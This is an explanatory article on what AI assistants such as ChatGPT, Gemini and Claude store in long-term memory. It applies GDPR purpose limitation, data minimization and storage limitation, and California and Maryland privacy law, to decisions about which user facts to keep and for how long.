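# What AI assistants should remember about their users: data minimization applied to long-term memory

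## How assistants remember people between conversations

Assistant memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all have it. A user who mentions in March that she is vegetarian can ask for dinner ideas in June and get recipes without meat, because the company has kept a record about her for three months. Under data protection law, a company must have a stated purpose for keeping personal data (purpose limitation), keep only the data that purpose requires (data minimization), and keep it only as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation). Applying these rules to an assistant means deciding which facts about a person it should keep, and that depends on what the software stores and where.

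### The model and its notes

An assistant consists of a large language model and an application around it. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it uses to produce text, and a conversation almost never changes them. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen (Loomba and Leong, 2026), explains that the application provides the memory by saving text and sending some of it back to the model with each new message. Even within a single conversation, the model has access to earlier messages only because the application re-sends them, or a summary of them, every time the user writes.

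Memory across conversations extends the same trick. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how stored memories affect answers, write the simplest version in two lines. The memory M is a set of short statements about the user, {m₁, …, mₙ}. When the user asks a new question q, the application builds the prompt

p = [M ‖ q]

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. The model then answers p. If M contains "is vegetarian" and "lives in Leeds", and the question is "What should I cook tonight?", the model receives all three as one piece of text. Nothing in the formula separates the statement that bears on dinner from the one that doesn't. The model has to sort that out while answering.

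Applications usually keep saved text in searchable storage, which Loomba and Leong compare to a conventional database of personal information, with the usual legal duties of access, correction and deletion. A company can find and remove the line "is vegetarian" from such a database, but it cannot remove a sentence from a trained model in the same way.

### One fact, from remark to answer

Suppose a user asks for help with a week of packed lunches and adds, "I am vegetarian."

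An assistant may save a remark from a chat because the user asks it to ("remember this") or, far more commonly, without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 real ChatGPT memories and found that the system had created 96 percent of them on its own initiative. Some systems extract memories after each message, some at the end of a session, and others through a background process that reviews many conversations later.

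The result is a new sentence that need not resemble the old one. When Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats, the fact appeared in her memory summary in English. That translation was harmless, but rewriting can introduce mistakes. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that concludes the user is no longer allergic. The user never said that, but once stored, the system's inference looks just like a fact she stated. The same could happen to our vegetarian if she asked how to roast a chicken for her father's birthday.

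The application then saves the statement under her account. It may add the statement to a structured profile or a summary of the conversation, or save the chat in searchable form. To make chats searchable, developers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

In June she asks what to cook for guests. An application that follows the formula above puts everything stored about her into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's own words. Pulipaka and colleagues cite system prompts that outsiders have extracted from assistants as evidence that this has been the usual method. An application can instead search the stored memories and add only those that match the question. An embedding search can connect "guests for dinner" with "is vegetarian" even though the question does not mention diet. The company stores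 her diet under either method, but the choice still affects privacy because the first adds her diet to every conversation, including one about a tax return, while the second adds it only when it matches the question.

Finally, the model writes an answer that leaves out meat. An assistant may also use the fact in a web search. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that ChatGPT may use to refine a restaurant search, so "vegetarian" can end up in a query that the user did not type.

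### The places a fact can sit

People use "memory" to mean several of the following things at once. The right-hand column shows what each might hold in the packed lunches example.

| Place | What it is | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text the model works from while it answers | Her own sentence, "I am vegetarian" |
| Saved memory | A single stored statement about the user | "Is vegetarian" |
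| Synthesized profile | A summary that the system writes and revises in the background from many conversations | "Cooks without meat and looks for vegetarian restaurants when she travels" |
| Source record | The chat, file or email behind a memory | The whole conversation about lunches |
| Training data | Chats that a company uses to adjust the parameters of its models | The same conversation, among a great many others |
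| Operational log | A copy for security, debugging or recovery | A memory that she has since deleted |

OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation about lunch can leave the memory "is vegetarian" in place. Users can open a summary of what ChatGPT remembers in the settings, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details ChatGPT can still use.

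Training causes the most confusion. An assistant that recalls someone's diet has not changed its parameters to do so, but the company may still use the conversation to train a later model. For personal ChatGPT accounts, a separate setting called "Improve the model for everyone" controls this. While it is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as chats. According to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on how Gemini uses personal data, Google does not train Gemini directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. It does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to produce an answer. A detail from an email can therefore reach the training data if Gemini used it to answer a prompt.

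Logs are easy to overlook because users don't see them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and its accompanying Q&A, Google keeps even temporary chats for 72 hours, partly in case a system fails. It keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes their activity. A company can truthfully say it has deleted a memory while the chat, the profile and a log all still contain the fact.

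### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's early memory shows why companies moved from single notes to profiles. OpenAI launched the feature in April 2024 with saved memories only. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the system wrote these during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became outdated because nothing revised them after an event such as the trip had passed.

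In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, a background process that builds a picture of the user from the chat history, so users no longer had to ask ChatGPT to remember things. For a year this process supplemented the saved list, because OpenAI judged it not good enough to stand alone. A rebuilt version followed on 4 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). Instead of a bulleted list, ChatGPT now writes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel (The Decoder, *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*). Some users can still switch back to the old list.

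OpenAI says it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory to address staleness, correctness and scale. The first two are closely connected, because a note that was true in July can be false in August, and ChatGPT then recommends late-night takeaways in Singapore to someone who is back in California. The system also has to handle hundreds of millions of users and histories that span several years. The new version needs about a fifth of the computing power to serve free users, which made it practical to offer it to them. OpenAI increased paying users' memory capacity at the same time.

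The company's own tests show large gains, according to The Decoder. Recall of facts rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following the user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent. On questions where the passage of time changes the right answer, the score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent, so the system still gets about one in four of these questions wrong.

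These tests reward an assistant for using what it has stored, but they don't measure how little it could have stored and still answered as well, which is what matters for data minimization. The method for fixing stale memories also favors keeping data. When the trip ends, the system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which makes the memory accurate again but also keeps it. A designer who took storage limitation seriously would first ask whether anyone still needs to know about the trip.

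### How Gemini and Claude do it

Google says Gemini's Memory feature refers to a user's stored chats and generates "personalised insights" from them. Google keeps those chats for 18 months unless the user picks another period. Users can also write instructions for Gemini, which remain until the user deletes them. In November 2026, Google began showing users their profile on a page that sorts personal details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*).

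Gemini can also search the source records when a user asks a question. If a user who has connected her Google apps asks for restaurants near her hotel, the model searches her email for the booking and for past reservations. One person's emails and photos often exceed, by orders of magnitude, the million tokens (fragments of words) that the model can process at once. The system therefore selects and condenses the parts that seem relevant and gives the model only those, a step Venkatachary calls "context packing". This means a fact can shape an answer without being saved as a memory.

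Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude used to keep a summary of the user's chats and update it every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during the conversation, and only a small number of organizations still have the daily summary. Anthropic gave the users it moved to the new system until 9 September 2026 to export their old memory. Searching past chats is a separate feature for paying users, and each search appears as a step in the conversation. Each project, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory, but chats outside the project can also draw on it unless the user separates them.

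In the same year, one large company switched from a list to a profile and another switched from a profile to a list of topics. Both formats can hold the same facts, but a list is easier for users to check. A user can read the entry "is vegetarian", judge it and delete it. A profile paragraph based on forty conversations may imply her diet, her income and the state of her marriage without stating any of them in a sentence she could delete.

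### Email, files and agents

Until recently, assistants could remember mostly what people had typed into them. ChatGPT can now also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and the region. Google says Gemini can draw on Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive), Google Photos, YouTube history, and the data saved in Search, Maps and Shopping. These connections are off until the user turns them on. The assistant can then learn from a caterer's confirmation that a user is vegetarian, even if she never told it.

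Such evidence is weaker than a user's own statement. Venkatachary concedes that Gemini may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. An inbox also contains information about other people, like the brother, who never agreed to talk to an assistant and may not know that one has read their messages.

Assistants collect still more information when they work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with other software and need to keep information from one step to the next. When Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegated tasks, runs in the cloud, it shares a single memory with ordinary Claude chats. When Gemini performs a task on a remote computer, it saves files there, and Google warns that these can include sensitive details from connected apps.

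New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* looks at the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that connects assistants to calendars, email, file storage and other services. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later she applies for disability accommodations, and the agent uses the earlier request, unprompted, to recommend insurance coverage. New America argues that once memory spreads over several services, it becomes hard to establish what data an agent has collected or to enforce a limit on collection. It acknowledges that personal data was never neatly confined to single apps, so the change is one of degree. The change is still considerable for someone designing an assistant's memory, because a filter on the chat window alone would miss most of what comes in.

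### Personal data, controllers and special categories

The main law here is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An account number or online identifier can make a person identifiable without a name if it allows someone to single them out, directly or in combination with other information.

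The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and storing data counts as processing it. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the company that runs the assistant. Google, for instance, provides Gemini through Google Ireland Limited in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and through Google LLC everywhere else. When an employer supplies the assistant to its staff, the employer is often the controller, and the AI company processes the data on its behalf.

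Special-category data, which gets extra protection, covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Diet is not on the list, but "is vegetarian" may reveal a religion when stored next to "fasts on certain days", or an illness when stored next to a list of medicines.

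Personal data includes inferences as well. California's privacy statute expressly treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, as Loomba and Leong point out, and the GDPR's definition is broad enough to cover a conclusion about a person, whether right or wrong. The law may still apply to a chat after the account number is removed, since a conversation that mentions someone's employer, street and rare illness can identify her.

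These definitions cover trivial facts as well as important ones. "Has two cats" and "prefers short answers" are both personal data when a company links them to an identifiable account. Whether additional conditions apply depends on how sensitive the data is. A company that limits its assistant's memory to harmless trivia reduces the damage a leak could do, but it still needs a stated purpose for storing those facts.

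## Stating what the memory is for

A designer must know what an assistant's memory is for before she can tell whether it needs to include a user's diet, which matters for suggesting recipes but not for correcting grammar. Purpose limitation therefore comes first, because data minimization and storage limitation both require comparing data with a purpose the company has already stated.

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a company may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process it further in a way incompatible with those purposes. The most detailed guidance on what counts as specified is a 2013 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced. The opinion interprets an older directive, but the GDPR kept the rule in nearly the same words.

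According to Inside Privacy's *Article 29 Working Party releases new opinion on purpose limitation*, the authorities wanted a purpose "detailed enough to determine what kind of processing is and is not included". Hogan Lovells' *Article 29 Working Party gives new guidance* lists their examples of purposes that are usually too vague unless the company adds more detail: "improving user experience", "marketing purposes", "IT security purposes" and "future research".

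A company may later find another use for data it already holds. In its press release on the opinion, the Article 29 Working Party (2013) accepted that some additional use has value, within limits, and described the rule as a balance between predictability and flexibility. Article 6(4) of the GDPR now lists five factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible with the old purpose:

- any link between the two purposes
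- the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is special-category data
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes

Suppose a user asks which cheeses are safe to eat and mentions that she is pregnant. A week later she asks for a sushi recipe, and the assistant warns her about raw fish. The two purposes are almost the same, she would expect the warning, and it protects her. If the company uses her pregnancy to show her advertisements for prams, the link between the purposes is weak, the data concerns her health, and a colleague who glances at her screen may learn about a pregnancy she has told nobody about. Encryption does not prevent this, because the advertisement itself reveals the pregnancy. Most cases are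 less clear, and Article 6(4) assigns no weights to the factors, so a company has to record how it weighed them.

### Why "personalization" is too broad

OpenAI says that ChatGPT uses memory to personalize responses, which helps users pick up where they left off and repeat themselves less. Those two benefits are more informative than the general aim of personalization, which fails the Working Party's test. Almost any fact about a user could make some answer more personal, so a designer cannot use that aim to justify leaving anything out. A user's salary could set the price range for a holiday, the state of her marriage could change the tone of advice about a weekend away, and her politics could determine which newspapers the assistant quotes.

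The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, describes the same problem in its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026). The draft links better customization to more personal data, which gives people an incentive to disclose it. If the purpose has no upper limit, a company can defend keeping each new fact as an improvement.

A settings page could still use "personalization" as a heading, provided that narrower purposes follow and the software uses memories only for those purposes. The 2013 opinion recommended layered notices, which put a short statement first and the detail beneath it. It also warned against using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it. Four narrower purposes would cover much of what people want from assistant memory.

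| Purpose | What it would permit | What it would not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a preference the user has stated | Keeping "is vegetarian" and using it to choose recipes or restaurants | Guessing her religion from her diet |
| Continue a project the user has named | Keeping the guest list and budget for her wedding, for use in chats about the wedding | Using the wedding budget to judge what car she can afford |
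| Respect a safety constraint | Keeping "allergic to peanuts" and checking it whenever she asks about food | Guessing at other illnesses, or raising the allergy in a chat about insurance |
| Find something in an earlier chat when the user asks | Searching old conversations for the novel it recommended in May | Reading all her conversations in the background to write a profile |

These purposes call for different designs. An allergy takes a few words to store, but the assistant must have access to it in any conversation where food might come up. A wedding produces pages of detail that the assistant needs only in chats about the wedding. If the company mixes both into a synthesized profile, it can apply different limits to them only if it records a purpose next to each statement, which is easy with a list of saved memories and much harder with a prose profile.

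The first row covers only preferences the user has stated. If a user asks for six meatless recipes and the assistant infers that she is vegetarian, that inference falls outside all four purposes. To keep such inferences, a company would have to add a fifth purpose, describe it to users and defend it. This restriction matters because ChatGPT created nearly all of the memories in Zannettou's sample without being asked. The system could still save a stated preference unprompted, but it could not save a remark just because it might be useful one day.

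### A legal basis for each purpose

A company that has stated a purpose still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Three matter most for a consumer assistant: the user has consented, the processing is necessary for a contract with her, or the company has a legitimate interest that her own interests do not override. If the company relies on legitimate interest, she has a right to object.

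Courts have read the contract basis narrowly. It fits a user's request to remember that she prefers short answers, because the assistant cannot do as she asks without storing the preference. A background profile is a poor fit, since ChatGPT still answers questions when a user turns memory off, so a company would have to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead.

Consent must be specific to a purpose and as easy to withdraw as to give. If a company relied on consent to collect a fact, it generally has to ask again before using that fact for something new. For data collected on another basis, recital 50 of the GDPR (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) allows a new use without a separate legal basis if that use is compatible with the original purpose. An incompatible use needs fresh consent or a specific law that permits it.

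Special-category data must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9, which for a commercial assistant usually means explicit consent. A peanut allergy is perhaps the easiest memory to justify, yet because it is health data, it needs more formal permission than a preference for short answers. The assistant can ask for consent with a yes-or-no question that states both the fact and the purpose: "Shall I remember your peanut allergy so that I can avoid peanuts in recipes?"

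### Model training

Memory and training are separate purposes, and OpenAI's products show that an assistant can remember a user without training a model on what she said. Personal accounts have a separate switch for training. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, but business customers can still use memory.

Google trains on the inferences behind Gemini's answers, and other companies also train on consumers' data. In August 2025, Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans to choose whether it could train on their chats. Meta began training on EU adults' public posts and conversations with Meta AI in May 2025, citing legitimate interests as its legal basis and offering a form for objections.

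It is doubtful that training is compatible, under Article 6(4), with a purpose such as following a user's preference. Training would use one person's memory to improve a product for everyone, and the model may later reproduce what it learned. Filtering out names and sensitive details reduces that risk. The Council of Europe also warns that users may not know a company is keeping their conversations and reusing them to optimize its systems. It is safer to treat training as a separate purpose, with its own legal basis and a setting that turns it on or off.

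The EU may soon make the legal basis easier to establish. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Its Article 88c would have allowed AI training on the basis of legitimate interests, with a right to object. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomed the idea because it considers consent barely workable.

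The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, at first dropped the article. Its presidency argued in a June 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, that singling out one legal basis for AI could create a special regime and prejudge a balance that companies must strike case by case. On 21 October the Council agreed a position that restores the article as Article 88bis.

Observers disagree about how much the new article would allow. In *AI*, a statement of 23 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb argues that the article would automatically make any processing "in the context of AI" lawful, even for data that people entered decades ago. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, describes a narrower change, in which companies rely on legitimate interests under the existing Article 6 and people keep their right to object. If noyb is right, the article could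 cover assistant memory as well as training, since remembering a user is processing in the context of AI. The company would still have to state a purpose, because Article 5(1)(b) applies whatever the legal basis.

Another amendment would weaken purpose limitation itself. The GDPR already treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. In February 2026 the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* spelled out that such research needs no Article 6(4) test and included research in "industry and other settings". An AI company could then try to present work on its next model as research and reuse memories without comparing the new purpose with the original one.

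White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council also decided to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament has yet to agree its position. Rudl expected one in February 2027, but in December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the Parliament's largest group had paused the talks. For now, a designer has to work with the existing GDPR.

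### Advertising

Advertising has little to do with why people confide in an assistant. Under the 2013 opinion, profiling for behavioral advertising almost always needs opt-in consent. A memory built from months of conversation is a more intimate profile than the browsing histories the authorities had in mind.

Companies differ on whether to use conversations with their assistants for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to select advertisements and posts, though at first not in the EU, Britain or South Korea. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics. When OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, it said that past chats could help select them and that advertisers would not see chats or memories. Anthropic said in the same month that Claude would stay free of advertising.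 Google said in 2025 that it did not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and would tell users if that changed.

A promise to keep memories from advertisers restricts disclosure but does not change the purpose for which the memories are used. A company that uses a memory to pick an advertisement is processing it for advertising, even if no advertiser sees it. OpenAI's help page on memory does not mention advertising, so a user who reads it to learn what her memories are for will not find out about this use.

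In the United States, campaigners want new legislation to settle the question. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes a model bill from the Consumer Federation of America that addresses the use of chatbot inferences for advertising and the unprompted labeling of users' personalities by chatbots. He points out that a rule limited to "inputs" and "outputs" may miss some of the risk, because an assistant also produces hidden intermediate text that can contain details about the user. A company could keep a promise not to use chats for advertising and still target ads with a profile derived from those chats.

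### Safety monitoring

After a user turns off ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI still makes "limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations", including context from her past conversations. It does so in temporary chats too. There is a good case for this, because a person who describes a plan to hurt someone should not be able to switch off the safety response through a personalization menu.

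The purpose still has to be specific. The authorities listed "IT security purposes" among descriptions that were too vague, and "rare, high-risk situations" is not much clearer. A company could instead say that it looks for signs of imminent suicide or planned violence, and describe what happens when it finds them. The Council of Europe's draft acknowledges a conflict, since safety monitoring in AI companions requires access to conversations that users expect to be private.

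A company may be able to base much of this monitoring on legitimate interests, but that basis is not enough for a stored conclusion that a user is suicidal, which is health data. The GDPR has an exception for protecting someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. OpenAI describes its safety uses as separate from personalization, and that separation should also keep safety notes out of personalization. If a company keeps a note about a crisis for safety reasons, the assistant should not bring it up a month later when the user asks for film recommendations.

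### Connected apps

When a user connects her email, she agrees that the assistant may read it for some purpose. If she connects it to find a hotel booking, she has not agreed to let the assistant study ten years of messages and write a profile of her. A consent screen that asks for "access to Gmail" names the data but not the purpose. A better one would ask for permission to search her email when she requests something from it. Her consent also does not cover the people who wrote to her, so the company would need another legal basis for using their data, most likely legitimate interests.

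Data also flows out through these connections. An assistant booking a table needs to tell the restaurant about a guest's peanut allergy but does not need to send the guest's medical history. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, recommends keeping detailed records internally and sharing only what the outside service needs, such as a yes-or-no confirmation or a token that does not identify the person. Once the service has the data, it may decide for itself how to use it, and the assistant's company can hold the service to the original purpose only by contract.

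### Does the cookie rule apply?

Some assistants store their memory on the user's own phone or computer. One example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars. Zhang and Zhu (2026) argue in *Memory as cookies?* that EU law already regulates such memory the same way it regulates cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser.

Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, anyone who stores information on a user's device, or accesses information already there, needs her prior consent unless the storage or access is strictly necessary for a service she has explicitly requested. Zhang and Zhu find that local memory meets their three criteria for this rule to apply: it consists of information, it sits on the user's device, and the software both stores it and reads it back. It also does what cookies do, such as recognizing the user and keeping her preferences between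 visits.

The directive's wording supports the argument, but this reading may make the rule too broad. The directive refers to storing *or* gaining access, so either would be enough. The rule would then also cover a word processor that saves a letter. Nobody asks for consent there because the user requested the saving, so whether consent is needed depends mostly on the exception for what users request.

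The exception separates memory the user has asked for from memory she has not. If a user says "remember that I am vegetarian", she has explicitly requested a service that cannot work without storing the fact. The same applies to the files of a project she has asked an agent to continue. If the software notes, unprompted, that she seems anxious about money, the company would need her consent. On-device memory would thus face roughly the same limits as those set by the narrow purposes in the table above.

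Zhang and Zhu raise a serious objection to their own proposal. Article 5(3) covers the user's device but not the company's servers, so a phone maker that kept memories on the phone would need consent where a cloud competitor might rely on legitimate interests. Companies might therefore abandon the design that exposes less data, because it would face the stricter requirement. Zhang and Zhu suggest using the Digital Omnibus to extend the exceptions to memory.

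The Council's October position would keep the cookie rule but add exemptions, including one for storage that White quotes as "necessary for the provision of a service". If the final law drops the requirement that the user explicitly requested the service, a company could avoid asking for consent by describing the service broadly. An assistant that follows stated preferences needs to store very little, but if the company describes the service as an assistant that "knows you", it needs to store nearly everything.

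### Can a general-purpose assistant name its purposes?

A company could object that stating a purpose for memory assumes the product has a fixed job, as a payroll system does. An assistant may help the same person with a tax return and a poem in one day, and nobody can predict what that person will ask a few months later. The Council of Europe's draft gives this objection some support, describing purpose limitation as increasingly difficult to put into practice when systems adapt continuously and combine data from many services.

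The objection is wrong because the company can state a purpose without knowing which topics will come up. It can keep a user's stated preferences in order to follow them, whether she asks about dinner or taxes. It also doesn't have to foresee every remark, because the software can check whether a stated purpose covers a remark when it is about to save it. If none does, the remark stays in the chat, where the user can still ask the assistant to find it.

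An assistant that saves information only for narrow purposes may lack a fact it needs later. Suppose a user mentions a dizzy spell in January and asks in June how to clean her gutters. An assistant that had kept everything might warn her about the ladder, while one with narrow purposes might not, because nobody saw a reason in January to save the remark. The assistant could have asked her then whether to keep the remark as a safety constraint, but it will not always recognize such moments. A company may decide that broader memory is worth having for cases like this. The Council of Europe would have the company document that trade-off and consider the effect on people's rights as well as performance.

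Agents seem to make the objection stronger, because they break a goal into steps that nobody planned. Webber warns that an agent can easily drift beyond the purposes a company has communicated, which can change the legal basis and create new duties to inform people. She recommends specifying what data an agent may use, which outside services it may call and when a person must approve a step. An agent that handles a support request, for example, might see only the customer's contact details and recent transactions related to that request. Even an agent with general abilities is given a particular task, and the company can limit what it reads and remembers to what that task requires.

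## Deciding whether an item is necessary and how long to keep it

A stated purpose narrows what an assistant may remember, but the company still has to decide whether to keep each fact. Suppose a user planning a holiday asks an assistant in June which snacks to take on the plane. She writes that she is allergic to peanuts, that she flies to Lisbon on 12 August and that all she has eaten today is toast. The assistant can use all three facts in its answer. Three provisions of the GDPR determine whether the company may keep them afterwards.

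Article 5(1)(c), the data minimization rule, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Article 5(1)(e) is the storage limitation rule. Article 25(2) applies both rules to default settings. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the product may process only the data each purpose needs, and this covers the amount of data, the use of it, the storage period and who has access. A designer can turn these provisions into four questions about each item:

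1. Does keeping it serve a stated purpose?
2. Would a less revealing version do?
3. Could the assistant ask again when it needs the fact?
4. When does the need end?

The assistant can save the allergy because it is a safety constraint, and the flight date because it belongs to a project the user has named. No stated purpose covers the toast, so it should not be kept after the chat.

The requirement that data be "adequate" limits how much a designer can trim. If the assistant shortens a user's "allergic to peanuts" to "avoids nuts", it may rule out almonds, which she can eat, and overlook peanut oil, which may harm her.

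### Necessary or merely useful

*Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle* (CIPL, 2025) argues that data minimization limits unnecessary data, not the total amount. On this reading, a huge dataset is acceptable if every item serves the purpose, but even one item can be excessive if it isn't needed for that purpose. CIPL, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, and more than 85 member companies help fund it.

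That is a fair reading of Article 5, which sets no maximum, so a user's 300 saved memories are not automatically too many. Under the same reading, a company must still apply a strict test to each memory. CIPL accepts that processing is necessary only when a company cannot reach its goal by less intrusive means, and that the data must be essential, "not merely useful". It gives the example of the French data protection authority refusing a pharmaceutical company's request for the records of all active patients at the medical centers in a study, most of whom did not have prostate cancer.

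Elsewhere in the same paper, CIPL is more permissive. It would allow additional data when the benefit outweighs the risk to people, and it wants regulators to accept that the value of some data becomes clear only later. Almost any memory could meet that standard. But CIPL is arguing mostly from model training, where developers cannot know in advance which examples will help. It expects a deployed system to process less data and recommends limiting retention at that stage. Assistant memory is part of a deployed system, so the case for flexibility is much weaker for memory than for training.

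CIPL also proposes asking whether more data still brings proportionate improvements or whether "returns flatten". A company can test this for memory by asking an assistant the same questions with and without a category of memories, such as past meals. If the answers are equally good, it can stop keeping that category.

According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), an agent's memory must hold only the minimum information the agent needs to operate. This limit covers personal information about users and third parties, and anything from which someone could infer a profile of them. The guide is for organizations that use agents and excludes domestic use, so it does not directly address an assistant that helps someone plan a holiday. The GDPR still applies to the company that provides such an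 assistant, because the exemption for household activities covers only the user.

The AEPD applies minimization to each step of a task as well as to the whole task. An agent that answers email needs the recipient's name to send a reply but not to check its grammar, and it does not need to analyze the text when sending it. An assistant can treat memory the same way, for example by leaving the user's allergy out of the step that looks up flight times.

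### The tests in California and Maryland

Most American states with privacy laws judge whether data is necessary by the purposes a company has disclosed, so a company can make more data count as necessary by disclosing more purposes. California and Maryland also limit the purposes themselves.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's (CPPA) regulations (2026) require the purpose of collecting or using personal data to match what consumers reasonably expect. Those expectations depend partly on the consumer's relationship with the business, the type and amount of data, how the business obtains it, how clearly the business explains its purpose, and whether consumers can tell that other companies are involved. Someone who installs a flashlight app, for instance, would not expect it to collect her location.

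Marketing counts towards these expectations, so a company that advertises an assistant as remembering everything could argue that its users expect it to. But the regulations also have a second test, which requires collection, use and retention to be reasonably necessary and proportionate. A business has to consider the minimum information needed for the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards against that harm. The CPPA gives automatic deletion within a set period as an example of a safeguard, so a short retention period can help to justify storing the item at all.

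A California business may use personal data for a purpose the consumer would not expect if the consumer consents, but it may still use only the data necessary for that purpose. European law is similar, since the data minimization rule in Article 5 of the GDPR still applies when a person consents.

In Maryland, a company may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service the consumer requested, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*. The company can judge this by what a reasonable consumer would expect. Sensitive data must be "strictly necessary", and Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* explains that a company may not collect sensitive data that fails this test, even with the consumer's consent.

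If a user explicitly asks an assistant to remember her peanut allergy, storing it is necessary, as it would be under the cookie rule. If she mentions a diagnosis while asking for a study timetable, the company would have to show that it cannot provide the timetable without storing the diagnosis. Under the GDPR, the company could ask for her explicit consent to a broader purpose, such as general health advice, and keep what that purpose requires. In Maryland, she would have to request the health advice as a service.

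The two laws also define sensitive data differently. Maryland's list includes precise location and immigration status, which are not among the GDPR's special categories, but omits political opinions and trade union membership, which the GDPR protects.

An earlier version of the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 541* went further and would have required consent to collect data solely to personalize content, but legislators removed that clause. According to Inside Privacy's *The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Set to Reshape the State Privacy*, one of the law's exceptions covers certain internal operations that consumers reasonably anticipate. A company might try to fit memory into that exception, but it would still have to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate.

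The law applies to processing from 1 April 2026, according to Kelley Drye's *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*. Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving a company 60 days to correct an alleged violation. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 per repeat violation.

### What it costs to ask again

An assistant that does not keep a fact can ask for it again. Recital 39 of the GDPR says that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. Whether asking again is reasonable depends on how often the assistant would have to ask and how much effort each answer would take. A rough estimate of the effort saved by keeping an item is

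saving = N × p × t

where N is the number of conversations in a period, p is the chance that a conversation needs the item, and t is the time the user would spend supplying it again. The figures below are invented, for a user who has 20 conversations a month.

| Item and period | N | p | t | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut allergy, one year | 240 | 0.15 | 10 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Flight date, until 12 August | 40 | 0.20 | 10 seconds | 80 seconds |
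| Flight date, the year after the trip | 240 | 0.01 | 10 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Toast for breakfast, one year | 240 | 0.002 | 5 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Suppose the designer decides that asking again is reasonable if it takes the user less than a minute over the period. The assistant would then keep the allergy and delete the flight date after the trip. It would not save the breakfast, which had already failed the purpose question. The designer might set a higher bar of five minutes for health data, because a leak could do more harm. The assistant would still keep the allergy, which exceeds that bar by only a minute.

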